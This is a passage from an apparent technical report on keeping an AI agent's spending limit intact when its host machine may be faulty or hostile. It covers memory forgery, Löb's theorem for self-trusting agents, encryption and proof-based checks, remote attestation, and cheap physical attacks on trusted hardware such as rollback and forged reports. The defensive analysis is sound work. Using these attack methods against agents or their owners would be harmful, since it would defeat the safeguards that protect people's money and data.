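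An agent can also examine its own memories for signs of tampering, and Orseau and Ring's *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* proves that this sometimes works. If the record contains an action that the agent's program would not have chosen, somebody has altered the record. For example, the bill-paying agent would never have refused a 5-euro bill with a total of 26. But a host that has the program can work out what the agent would have done and forge a record to match. The paper describes an environment that lets the record grow, cuts off the end, changes the last remaining observation and repeats this indefinitely without the agent ever finding an inconsistency.

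They then give the agent a trustworthy watch, so it knows how many steps have passed. The watch exposes a shortened record, but not a forged one of the right length. They argue, without a full proof, that agents that seek reward or accurate predictions can still be deceived without limit, because these agents settle into predictable habits. The bill-paying agent is completely predictable. An agent that always seeks new knowledge can be deceived only a limited number of times, because the environment can't predict what it will do.

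### Evidence from outside the machine

The watch is a simple case of evidence from outside. The bill-paying agent could get such evidence by asking the bank for a list of the day's payments. If the payments add up to 90 euros and the stored total is 26, the agent has found the fault. This is a very good test for accidental faults, because a fault in the agent's memory is unlikely to alter the bank's list by the same amount.

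A hostile host can change the list before it reaches the agent. If the bank adds a digital signature, any change to the list invalidates the signature, but the agent checks the signature on the host's processor, so the host can make the check succeed anyway. Evidence from outside reaches the agent as data in memory, like everything else. If the host can write to all of the agent's memory, f is 1 whatever the source of the evidence.

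The owner is in a better position because she can read the bank's list on her own phone, where the host can't alter what she sees. But she may learn of the overspending only after it has happened. The bank's limiter from the previous section avoids this delay because the bank has the evidence and can refuse payments above the limit. So outside evidence avoids the problem of forged passes, as long as whoever draws the conclusion also has a trustworthy machine. Signed hardware reports, which a later section covers, are an attempt to provide such evidence about the host's machine itself.

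An agent that assigns a 1 per cent probability to its host being dishonest has little reason to change how it pays bills. If the host is honest, the agent's normal rules are right, and if the host controls everything, the agent's decisions have no effect. The risk matters more to the owner, who has to decide whether to send the agent to that host with her bank password.

### Trusting proofs by an equal

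Even if an agent knows that its hardware is perfect, it can vouch only to a limited extent for another agent that reasons as it does, including an improved version of itself. This limit comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Let T be the system of axioms and rules in which the agent writes its proofs, and let □P mean that T proves P. The statement □P → P then expresses that T is reliable about P. One might expect T to prove this for every P. According to Löb's theorem, T proves it only when T already proves P. Demski and Garrabrant write the theorem as

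□(□P → P) → □P.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. By a method of Gödel's, there is a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then P", or □L → P.
2. If T proves L, it also proves □L → P. It also proves □L, because it can verify its own proofs. It therefore proves P. T can carry out this argument itself, so it proves □L → □P.
3. Suppose T also proves □P → P. Then it proves □L → P.
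4. By step 1, this is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. T therefore proves □L and, by step 3, P.

Suppose a new version of the bill-paying agent will order a payment only after finding a proof in T that the payment is safe. Before handing over, the old version tries to prove in T that the new one will never overspend. The natural argument is that any payment T proves safe is safe. This requires T to prove □P → P for every payment, including when P is "a payment of 1,000 euros is safe". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove P. T also proves by simple arithmetic that P is false, so T would be inconsistent and could prove any payment safe.

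*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* lists this obstacle among the long-term problems of verifying systems that modify themselves. The obstacle is separate from uncertainty about the platform, because none of the five steps depends on the hardware. Better hardware would not remove it, and an agent that avoids it can still run on faulty hardware. If the old version reasons in a system stronger than T, it can prove that T is reliable and approve the new version, but a flipped bit can still make the new version overspend.

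The obstacle also blocks only general trust in proofs that nobody has seen yet. If the new version submits a proof with each payment order, the old one can check each one, as in proof-carrying code. If the new version uses the plain rule "refuse the bill if the sum exceeds 100", the old one can verify the rule directly and needn't trust any proofs the new version finds. Similarly, CakeML's developers could verify a compiler that compiles itself because the compiler doesn't act on theorems of its own.

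An agent that reasons about its own choices can also go wrong because of Löb's theorem. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either 5 dollars or 10. It searches for a proof that taking the 5 leads to more money than taking the 10. If it finds one it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. Let P be "if the agent takes the 5 it gets 5 dollars, and if it takes the 10 it gets nothing". If P is provable, an agent that searches for long enough will find the proof and take the 5. P is then true, because the agent gets 5 dollars and the second half of P has a false premise. The agent's proof system T can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □P → P, where □P means that P is provable in T. By Löb's theorem T then proves P, so the agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

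Simply giving agents more trust in their successors causes a different problem. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study agents that treat their future versions as an ordinary part of the world. In their model, the simple approaches either prevent the agent from approving obviously safe changes to itself or allow it to put off an important task forever. In the second case, a bill-paying agent could conclude every day that tomorrow's version will certainly pay the rent, and so never pay it.

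Two partial answers are known. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a form of □P → P in the proof assistant HOL4. They assumed the existence of a large cardinal, a kind of infinity that the usual axioms of mathematics don't guarantee. This let them build a model of HOL's logic inside HOL and show that whatever the logic proves is true in the model. The result is consistent with Löb's theorem because the trusting system assumes more than the system it trusts. A long line of successors would use up the extra assumptions, so they also described an extension that uses an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals.

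The other answer is to accept less than certainty. *Logical Induction*, published by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues in 2016, presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it finds proofs. It treats the probabilities as prices at which imaginary traders can bet, and sets them so that no trader with an efficient strategy can win without limit while risking only a limited loss. Over time, the algorithm becomes confident that no proof of a given length will derive a contradiction from its axioms, even as that length grows very fast. It also comes to trust its later judgement. Roughly, if it supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above 90 per cent, then under that supposition it already gives the statement about that probability. This avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem because the algorithm never has to prove that its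 later self is right. But the guarantees hold only in the long run and don't limit how wrong it may be in the short run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use.

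## Running on a hostile host with cryptography alone

A host that can write to all of the agent's memory can forge the result of any test the agent runs, but it can't forge something that depends on a secret key it has never seen. In a cryptographic defense, the owner or her bank keeps such a key on their own machine. The host can still do anything it likes to the agent, but some of what it does becomes useless.

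The problem predates language models. In the 1990s many researchers expected the internet to fill with mobile agents, programs that would travel from computer to computer, compare prices and pay for what they chose. Protecting a computer from a malicious visiting program seemed manageable, for example with proof-carrying code, but many believed that protecting the program from a malicious computer required tamper-resistant hardware. In 1998 Tomas Sander and Christian Tschudin argued that it did not. They described how a host could evaluate certain functions in encrypted form, and how an agent might sign its results without revealing its signing key.

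In their 2003 survey, *(How) Can Mobile Agents Do Secure Electronic Transactions on Untrusted Hosts?*, Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle conclude that nobody can prevent a host's attacks as such, and that the realistic aim is to make them useless or at least detectable. Network encryption has the same aim, since eavesdroppers can still intercept messages but can't understand them.

### Six things a host can do

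| What the host does to the bill-paying agent | What cryptography can do about it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reads its data | Prevent it | The host can compute on encrypted data, though only the holder of the key can then read the result |
| Alters its program or data | Reveal it | The bank can refuse any order that lacks a proof that the original program produced it |
| Feeds it false inputs | Reveal some of them | A forged bill lacks the electricity company's signature, but a clock reading from the host has no signature to check |
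| Restores an old spending total | Neither, unless someone outside keeps a record | The old total is genuine |
| Runs many copies | Neither, unless someone outside keeps a record | Every copy is genuine |
| Switches it off | Neither | The host doesn't have to forge anything |

The most easily overlooked attack is restoring an old total. Suppose the agent signs its stored total so that the host can't make one up. The memory contains a signed total of 0 in the morning and 90 by evening. If the host puts back a copy of the morning's memory, the signature is still valid because the agent did sign that total. Encrypting the total doesn't help, because the host can copy it without reading it.

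A cleverer program wouldn't help either, because what a program does next depends only on its memory and its inputs. If the host restores all of the agent's memory and repeats the morning's inputs, including clock readings and random numbers, the agent will do exactly what it did that morning.

The remedy is a record that the host can't rewind. The bank could number the day's payments and accept each number only once. If the host then restores the morning's memory, or runs ten copies of the agent, the extra orders are all for "payment number 1", so the bank refuses them.

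Numbering alone still leaves a gap. The host can run two copies in the morning and give one a bill for 90 euros and the other a bill for 10. It sends the bank the first copy's order as payment number 1. It then gives the second copy, whose total is only 10, a bill for 85 euros, and sends the result as payment number 2. The bank has now paid 175 euros. To prevent this, each order must also contain a hash of the order before it, and the bank must accept only an order that continues from the last one it paid. (A counter inside trusted hardware can keep such a record on the host's own machine.)

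All this assumes that the host can't sign orders itself, which is hard to ensure when the agent carries the signing key. Claessens and colleagues describe the simpler precaution of giving the agent only a small amount of money. Each morning the owner could give the agent electronic coins worth 100 euros, and the bank would honour each coin only once. A host that steals, copies or restores the coins can still spend no more than 100 euros of the owner's money that day. The spending limit S therefore holds on every possible host, provided that nobody can forge the bank's coins and that the agent has no other access to the account. The owner loses control over who receives the money, but if she cares only about the limit, few methods are better.

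### Computing on data the host cannot read

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a host add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Recent work on encrypted language models mostly uses the CKKS scheme. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives its formulas. CKKS works with polynomials, but whole numbers are enough to show how addition works. In this toy version, all arithmetic is modulo 10,000, so only the last four digits count. The owner's secret key is s = 123.

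1. To encrypt an amount m, the owner picks a random number a and a small error e. She computes b = 10m + e − a × s. The encrypted amount is the pair (a, b).
2. For the total of 40 euros she picks a = 2,718 and e = 2. This gives the pair (2,718, 6,088).
3. For a bill of 25 euros she picks a = 3,141 and e = −1. This gives (3,141, 3,906).
4. The host adds the two pairs and gets (5,859, 9,994). It doesn't know s and learns neither amount.
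5. The owner decrypts the result by computing a × s + b, which is 651. She divides by 10, rounds, and gets 65.

Without the errors, anyone who knew a few of the amounts could solve the equations for s. But nobody knows a feasible way to do it when the errors are included and the polynomials have tens of thousands of coefficients. The assumption that no feasible way exists is called ring learning with errors, or ring-LWE.

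Multiplication is harder. Multiplying two of the decryption formulas produces a term in s², so the owner has to supply an encrypted version of s² that lets the host turn the result back into a pair. Each multiplication also uses up part of the modulus, so after a limited number of them the host has to refresh the encrypted number. This step, called bootstrapping, takes more computation than any other operation in CKKS.

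The host can't follow a branch that depends on encrypted data, because it can't read the condition's value. To test whether the new total is at most 100, it evaluates a polynomial whose result is close to 1 for yes and close to 0 for no. The host then computes total + ok × bill, where ok is the encrypted result of the test. This gives the right total in both cases.

The security theorem concerns a guessing game. The owner tosses a coin to choose one of two amounts, both known to the host, and sends it encrypted. If ring-LWE is hard, any host with feasible computing power guesses which amount she sent with probability at most

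½ + ε,

where ε is negligibly small. The theorem assumes nothing about the host's hardware or software. It does assume that the host never learns what encrypted numbers of its own making decrypt to, so an owner who visibly pays or refuses in response to each one may give away information.

Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cerium* that the theorem also doesn't imply that the answer is right. In the toy example, the host can subtract 250 from the second number of the result, leaving 9,744. The owner then decrypts a total of 40 instead of 65, so the host has cancelled a 25-euro payment without learning the total.

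Another difficulty is that only the holder of the key can read the result. *Cryptographic security for mobile code*, a paper from IBM, argues that computing with encrypted functions works only if the host learns nothing from it, and that otherwise the owner must trust a third party at least minimally. Claessens and colleagues explain that a host that could read the output could rerun the agent with many different inputs and keep the most favorable output. The bill-paying agent's host would have an encrypted decision that it couldn't act on. The bank could hold the key and decrypt the decision, but it could instead compare the total with 100 itself. Encryption is therefore more useful for hiding the bills' contents than for enforcing the limit.

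### Proving that the stated program ran

Succinct proofs deal with the host that alters the agent. Suppose the agent has paid three bills today:

| | Payment 1 | Payment 2 | Payment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total before | 0 | 40 | 65 |
| Bill | 40 | 25 | 30 |
| Total after | 40 | 65 | 95 |

One rule of the program is that the first two rows add up to the third. The bank could easily check three columns, but not the billions of steps in a long computation. Polynomials make a much shorter check possible:

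1. For each row, the host finds the polynomial that takes the row's values at x = 1, 2 and 3. Call these U, V and W.
2. The host sends the bank a short fingerprint of all three polynomials, after which it can't change them without being caught.
3. The bank picks a random x, say 10. The host replies that U(10) = −180, V(10) = 625 and W(10) = 445, with evidence that these values match the fingerprint.
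4. The bank checks that −180 + 625 = 445.

If the host had changed the last total from 95 to 5, W(10) would be −2,795 and the check would fail. The error in the sum would be −45(x − 1)(x − 2), which is zero only at x = 1 and x = 2, so nearly every other choice of x would also have exposed the change. In general, a polynomial of degree d that isn't zero everywhere has at most d zeros. If the bank picks x from p possible values, a false table passes with probability at most d/p. For a table with a million columns and p of about 2¹²⁸, that is less than one in 10³².

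Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime. They use similar checks to enforce the other rules, for example that each total starts where the last one ended and that none exceeds 100. They usually compute x by hashing the fingerprint, so the host can prepare the whole proof without waiting for the bank.

The theorem is called soundness. If no private data would make the program's rules hold for the claimed output, a host with feasible computing power can get the bank to accept a proof with probability at most ε. The hardness assumption varies between systems, but a common one is that nobody can find two pieces of data with the same hash. Systems that compute x by hashing also assume that the host can't manipulate the hash to get a convenient x.

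A host can still restore the morning's total, run the genuine program on it and produce a valid proof. The proof must therefore include a fingerprint of the program's starting state, and the bank must check that it matches the state after the last accepted payment. The bank then needs to remember only one fingerprint, and S holds for every payment it accepts, whatever the host does. This also protects against accidents. If a disturbance changes the stored total from 90 to 26, the state no longer matches the bank's fingerprint, and the agent can't produce an acceptable proof. The platform assumption M now covers the bank's machine but not the host's.

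### What encryption and proofs cost for a language model

Both methods take little computation for a sum and a comparison, but a great deal for a language model. Jayashankar and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model with 8 billion parameters, on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). On one NVIDIA B200 processor, the model took 241 seconds to produce the first token of its reply, about 12,000 times as long as the 0.02 seconds it took without encryption. The model's weights, once encoded for the encrypted computation, would have filled 112 terabytes, but the researchers compressed them to just under one terabyte.

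Encrypted computation is quickly getting faster. In *TurboFHE*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a compiler that divides such a computation among several processors. On a single H100, they processed a 128-token prompt in 94.5 seconds, compared with 370 seconds for Jayashankar and colleagues. That is still about 3,000 times slower than running without encryption. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Themis, an open-source system for the same model that reduces the work of encoding the weights.

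Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) survey systems that prove a given model produced a given output in *Toward Web 4.0*. They report that zkLLM can prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives more detailed measurements of zkLLM on a smaller model.

| Source | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Encrypted Llama 3 8B, 128-token prompt | 241 seconds on one B200, 43 on eight |
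| You and colleagues | Encrypted Llama 3 8B, 128-token prompt | 94.5 seconds on one H100, 25.3 on eight |
| Fan and colleagues | Encrypted Llama 3 8B, 128-token prompt | 366.4 seconds on one H100 |
| Park and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, 4,096-token prompt with the last 128 encrypted | 85 seconds for the prompt and 33 for each token of the reply, on eight RTX 4090s |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | zkLLM proof for Llama 2 7B | 388.3 seconds to prove, 183 kilobytes, 2.36 seconds to check |
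| Xia and colleagues | zkPyTorch proof for Llama 3 8B | 150 seconds per token |

At 33 seconds a token, a 50-token reply takes nearly half an hour. This is too slow for conversation, but the bill-paying agent could wait that long. Jayashankar and colleagues suggest similar non-urgent uses, such as a hospital's analysis of genetic data.

These encrypted systems protect the prompt but not the agent's program, because the server holds the model's weights unencrypted. They also bring back a premise much like M. The host can only add and multiply, so polynomials replace several of the model's functions, and each polynomial is accurate only within a certain range. Fan and colleagues set the ranges from sample texts and acknowledge that other inputs may fall outside them. In a test without encryption, the polynomials made the model only slightly worse at predicting text, but Fan and colleagues give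 no such figure for the encrypted model. Jayashankar and colleagues leave robustness to adversarial inputs for future work. That robustness matters here because whoever writes the bills can choose the inputs.

Proofs that need less computation usually guarantee less or cover smaller models. The faster scheme in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to a whole run in 5.8 milliseconds, and the client checks the 3.4-megabyte proof in about 12 milliseconds. But the proof contains only the values along a path through the network, so a host that alters values elsewhere may go undetected in a single check. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, which lets many machines share the work. Its proofs are about 6.9 kilobytes per layer for networks up to 768 numbers wide, which is narrower than Llama 3 8B at 4,096.

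Xia and colleagues also describe an optimistic approach that normally needs no proofs. The bank accepts the host's answer provisionally, and anyone can recompute it and challenge it within a set period. This has worked for a 7-billion-parameter model on an ordinary PC. It requires at least one honest challenger, and the bank would have to hold each payment until the challenge period ended.

An owner who wants to keep data secret from the host and also verify the host's work needs a proof that the encrypted computation was done correctly. That computation is thousands of times longer than the original, so this looks infeasible for language models for now.

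### Certificates for single actions

An owner who cares only about what the agent does may not need a proof about the whole language model. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that an agent attach a succinct proof to each important action, showing that the action satisfies an agreed policy. The agent can be a black box, unlike in proof-carrying code, where the proof is about the program.

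Gabbay translates logic into arithmetic by representing true as 0 and false as any positive number. "t equals u" becomes (t − u)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose the policy is that the payee is the electricity company (number 7) or the landlord (number 9), and that the new total is the old total plus the bill. For payee c this becomes

(c − 7)² × (c − 9)² + (new − old − bill)² = 0.

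With c = 9, an old total of 40, a bill of 25 and a new total of 65, both terms are 0, so the payment is valid. With c = 8, the first term is 1, so the payment is invalid. Checking the spending limit requires another term that is 0 when the new total is at most 100 and 1 otherwise.

The certificate identifies the policy, the version of the compiler that translated it, the action, the public data and the settings of the proof system. It also contains a proof that the policy's formula equals 0 for some private data w. The receiver checks the proof and refuses the action if the check fails.

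This is a promising way to divide the work, because a policy of a few lines is far smaller than a language model and should take much less computation to prove. But the policy must account for a hostile host. The certificate shows only that suitable data w exists, and the host may have invented it. If the policy only requires a bill for the right amount, the host can make one up, so the policy should require a bill with the company's signature. It should also refer to the bank's latest record, or the host can reuse an old total.

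Gabbay states that a certificate doesn't show that the policy was wise or that the compiler had no bugs. The paper works through small examples and doesn't measure overhead. It leaves methods for auditing policies and verifying the compiler to future work.

### An agent that carries its own key

An agent that signs payments on the host's machine needs some form of signing key there. Sander and Tschudin suggested "undetachable" signatures, in which the ability to sign is inseparable from the owner's conditions. Claessens and colleagues describe a version from 2000 based on RSA, a widely used signature scheme:

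1. The owner computes h, a hash of her name and her conditions, such as "electricity only, at most 30 euros".
2. She signs it with her private key d, which gives k = hᵈ modulo a large number n. The agent carries h and k but not d.
3. The host computes x, a hash of its own name and its offer.
4. The host computes hˣ and kˣ modulo n. Since kˣ = (hˣ)ᵈ, the second number is a valid signature on the first.

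The host can sign offers this way, but every signature is tied to the owner's conditions, so the bank can refuse an order for 1,000 euros. However, the host can still sign 20 orders for 30 euros each.

Program obfuscation, a more general idea, would scramble the whole agent so that it still worked but the host couldn't extract its secrets. Ideally, anyone with the scrambled program would learn no more than they could by giving it inputs and reading its outputs. In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program.

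In rough outline, their central trick uses an agent that contains a signing key and two other long secret numbers, α and β. Given the input α, the agent returns β. Given a program as input, it runs that program on α and prints the signing key if the result is β. Someone who can only send inputs would need to guess α or β, and both are too long to guess. But a host that has the agent's code, however scrambled, can give the agent a copy of itself as input. The copy returns β on input α, so the agent prints the key. The full proof needs more steps for programs that accept only inputs of a fixed size.

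Nobody would design a payment agent like that, and the theorem doesn't rule out hiding the secrets of more sensible programs. Barak and colleagues also defined a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs for the same inputs, nobody can feasibly tell which one a scrambled program came from. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to construct it from hardness assumptions that cryptographers had already studied. Their construction is theoretical and far too slow to run an agent.

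The weaker goal can be enough to protect a key. Suppose program A signs any order of up to 100 euros, and the host wants a signature on a particular order for 1,000 euros.

1. Some signature schemes allow a "punctured" key, which can sign every message except one. Let program B be the same as A, but with a key punctured at the 1,000-euro order.
2. A refuses that order anyway, so A and B always give the same outputs.
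3. The host therefore can't tell a scrambled A from a scrambled B.
4. B can't help the host to sign the 1,000-euro order. If a scrambled A could, the host would have a way to tell the two apart, which contradicts step 3.

So the host can't use the scrambled agent to sign the forbidden order. But it can still run the agent ten times with a total of 0 and get ten signed orders for 90 euros each. Even perfect obfuscation wouldn't prevent this, because the host can restore any memory the scrambled program has to an earlier state. The bank still has to keep its record to enforce the daily limit.

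### Hardness as one more layer

Each of these guarantees replaces an assumption about the host's machine with a mathematical one, for example that ring-LWE is hard. Like the lowest layer of a verified stack, such an assumption is unproved, and everything above relies on it. Proving it would also prove that P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem. The evidence for such assumptions is that many capable people have tried to break these schemes and failed.

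That kind of evidence became weaker in July 2026. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures, had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic then reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For a scheme meant to withstand 2¹²⁸ steps of computation, that would leave 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. The model took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to use. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

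Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack did no damage. HAWK also relies on a different mathematical problem from ring-LWE, so its failure is not direct evidence against homomorphic encryption. But two years without a successful attack was stronger evidence of security when only a few experts could look for one. Schemes that AI systems have also tried hard to break, without success, now deserve more confidence than schemes that are merely old.

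A false hardness assumption endangers every agent whose signature scheme depends on it, on every host at once, whereas a bad memory chip endangers only one agent. Running copies of an agent on four hosts doesn't protect against this if all four use the same scheme. A bank can reduce the risk by requiring two signatures on each order, from schemes based on unrelated problems, so that an attacker has to break both.

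The timing of a break also matters. If somebody breaks the signature scheme next year, the bank can switch to another, and this year's payments will still have been within the limit. Secrecy is more fragile, because a host can store the owner's encrypted bills today and read them once somebody finds an attack on the encryption.

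## Trusted hardware and remote attestation

Encrypting a language model's computation can make it thousands of times slower. Trusted hardware instead runs the program at nearly full speed inside a processor that blocks the host's access to it. A trusted execution environment isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the host operating system, and encrypts whatever the program keeps in main memory. Intel's SGX isolates a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, which includes its own operating system.

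Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that this hardware separates three roles that usually go together. A cloud company runs the chip, the chip's maker secures it, and the customer controls the data. The owner of the bill-paying agent no longer has to trust the host with the running total, but she has to trust the maker. She also needs evidence that one of the maker's chips is running her agent.

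### Checking a distant machine before sending it a secret

Remote attestation is meant to supply that evidence. Suppose the owner wants to give the agent on a rented server a key for signing payment orders.

1. While the server loads the agent, a trusted part of the processor computes a hash of the program and its starting data. This hash is called the measurement.
2. The owner sends a challenge, which is a random number she has never used before.
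3. Inside its protected memory, the agent creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private.
4. The processor puts the measurement, the challenge and the agent's public key into a report, and signs it with a key that only the chip holds.
5. The owner checks the signature. A certificate from the maker confirms that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip with up-to-date firmware.
6. She compares the measurement with the hash of the agent she built herself, and the challenge with the one she sent.
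7. If everything matches, she encrypts the payment key with the agent's public key and sends it. Only the agent can decrypt it.

The challenge stops the host from reusing an old report, and the report includes the agent's public key so that the host can't substitute its own.

After attestation, the owner knows that a chip with a certified key signed a report about her program after she sent her challenge. To know that the program will stay within 100 euros a day, she still needs a proof of M ⇒ S for the same program whose hash she checked. The measurement also describes the program only as it started, so it stays the same even if a malformed bill lets somebody take over the agent an hour later.

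With attestation, the platform assumption M no longer requires an honest host. It still requires that the processor works and keeps the host out, and that nobody has extracted a signing key or persuaded the maker to certify a false one. In the earlier example, 100 of 100,000 machines belonged to hostile hosts, and all 100 passed the agent's self-test. If the hosts of only two of these machines can forge an attestation report, a machine that passes attestation has about a 0.002 per cent chance of being hostile, down from about 0.1 per cent with the self-test. If all the hostile hosts can forge one, attestation is no better than the self-test.

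Tying an attestation report to the right connection is difficult. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven methods, and with all of them a client could still verify a genuine server while sending its data to a compromised machine. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), this happens because the protocol checks which software is running but not where. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp.

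### A counter the host cannot turn back

Protected memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the agent has to save its total on the host's disk. The agent can encrypt the record, but the host can still return an older copy after a restart.

A hardware counter prevents this. It is a small piece of tamper-resistant memory whose value can only go up. Suppose the counter stands at 17, and the agent's last record has the number 17 and a total of 40 euros. When a bill for 50 euros arrives, the agent does the following:

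1. It raises the counter to 18 and checks that this is exactly one more than the number in its last record.
2. It saves a new encrypted record with the total 90 and the number 18.
3. It orders the payment.

After a restart, the agent accepts only a record whose number equals the counter's value. An older record has a lower number, so the agent rejects it. The host also can't get a second payment by running two copies of the agent. If both start from record 17, the first raises the counter to 18 and pays. The second then raises it to 19 instead of the expected 18, so it stops without paying.

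The order of the steps matters. Suppose the agent saved each record first and raised the counter afterwards. With the total at 40, the host could attack it like this:

1. The host presents a bill for 5 euros. The agent saves "total 45, number 18", and the host cuts the power before the counter moves.
2. The agent restarts from record 17 and receives a bill for 55 euros. It saves "total 95, number 18", raises the counter to 18 and pays.
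3. The host cuts the power again and hands back "total 45, number 18". The number matches, so the agent accepts the record and pays another 55 euros.

The day's spending is now 150 euros. Raising the counter first prevents this, because the agent never creates two records with the same number. But a power cut between the first two steps leaves no record that matches the counter, and the agent can't continue until the owner has checked the total with her bank.

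Counters of this kind can be slow and wear out. In a 2017 paper on ROTE, Siniša Matetic and colleagues reported that incrementing an SGX counter took up to a quarter of a second, and that its memory failed after about a million writes. An agent that makes 100 payments a day would take 27 years to wear out the memory, but a busy server might take only days. ROTE instead has a group of protected machines keep counters for one another.

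The host can still set the clock forward, so the agent should send the bank a fresh challenge and ask for a signed date in reply. The agent checks the signature inside protected memory, where the host can't tamper with the check.

### Proofs about the code that does the isolating

Part of a trusted execution environment is software, and researchers have verified some of it. In 2017 Andrew Ferraiuolo and colleagues presented Komodo, a small program called a monitor that runs on an Arm processor and creates isolated environments like those of SGX. The hardware only has to provide a region of memory that the operating system can't reach, along with a few other basic features. The monitor implements everything else in machine code with a machine-checked proof.

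The proof shows that the monitor follows its specification and that the specification keeps secrets. To state the second part, write s ~ t if the host can't tell the machine states s and t apart. For example, the agent's total might be 40 in s and 90 in t. The theorem has roughly this form:

if s ~ t, and the host takes the same step in both, then the resulting states s′ and t′ satisfy s′ ~ t′.

By induction, no sequence of steps reveals the total, except for what the agent deliberately releases. A second theorem of the same form shows that the host can't influence the agent's memory except through the agent's inputs. Neither theorem covers leaks through timing or the cache.

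In 2022 Xupeng Li and colleagues extended this kind of proof to a commercial design, Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, which protects virtual machines called realms. The host's software still decides how much memory each realm gets, but it can't read that memory. Li and colleagues verified the firmware that enforces this. This was considerably harder than verifying Komodo because several processor cores can run the firmware at once and change the same memory tables. In 2023 Anthony Fox and colleagues at Arm described how they had applied proofs, model checking and testing to the firmware's specification and a prototype while other engineers were still changing both. Arm's product teams adopted the methods.

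These proofs remove a good deal of software from the trusted base. They still assume that the chip isolates memory as its manual describes, and that memory returns what the firmware last wrote there.

### Misleading answers from a hostile operating system

The host can also attack a protected program without breaking the chip, because a program inside SGX still depends on the operating system for files, network connections and new memory. In 2013 Stephen Checkoway and Hovav Shacham showed that a hostile operating system can answer requests for these resources in ways that make the program harm itself. They called these Iago attacks, after the adviser who deceives Othello.

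Suppose the agent asks for fresh memory to hold a PDF bill, and the operating system replies with the address of the running total. The agent copies the bill there and overwrites its own total. The processor allows this because the agent is writing to its own memory. A proof about the agent would normally assume that newly allocated memory doesn't overlap memory already in use, but that assumption is false on this platform.

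One remedy is to prove the agent correct for every answer the operating system could give, just as Moon and Varshney's proof covers every action a model could propose. The agent then has to check the answers. It can easily check whether a new block of memory overlaps an old one, but it can't tell from the answer alone whether a file is the latest version or a message was sent.

TDX and SEV-SNP avoid many Iago attacks because the operating system runs inside the protected area with the agent. The trusted base then includes that whole operating system, though it could be a verified one. The host still controls the hypervisor, which runs the virtual machines. *Heckler* (Schlüter et al., 2024) showed that a malicious hypervisor could defeat the protection by interrupting a virtual machine at chosen moments.

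### Attacks for less than 1,000 dollars

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on trusted hardware, each using a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory. A fourth followed in September 2026. All four require control of the server's software and brief physical access to the machine.

| Attack | Effect | Cost of equipment | Affected products |
|---|---|---|---|
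| Battering RAM (2025) | Reads and changes protected memory | Under 50 euros | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Extracts the key that signs SGX reports | Under 1,000 dollars | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Extracts Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | Under 1,000 dollars | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory |
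| DDRop (2026) | Makes old data pass for current data, and forges TDX reports | 159 dollars in parts | Intel TDX and Scalable SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory |

The costs matter because defenders of trusted hardware had often argued that physical attacks needed a well-equipped laboratory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work put the price of such equipment at around 170,000 dollars, but they bought theirs second-hand. The figures for the other attacks in 2025 come from KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with colleagues in Birmingham, and from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

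The weakness comes from a decision to protect more memory. Early versions of SGX protected only a few hundred megabytes but encrypted them more strongly. Intel and AMD weakened the encryption to cover the terabyte that a server may need. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same address now always produces the same encrypted text. Someone watching the memory could therefore notice that the agent's total had returned to an earlier value, without knowing the value. Such repetitions can reveal a key. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the encryption on existing processors with an update.

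Server memory also doesn't guarantee freshness, so the processor can decrypt what it reads but can't tell whether it is the latest version. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits this by making chosen writes disappear, so that the processor reads old data as if it were new. If an agent keeps a running total in memory and the write that raises it from 40 to 90 euros disappears, the agent may read 40 again and accept another bill for 60 euros. The hardware counter protects the saved record, but it protects the working copy only if the agent compares the two before every payment. Even then, an attacker could target something else in memory.

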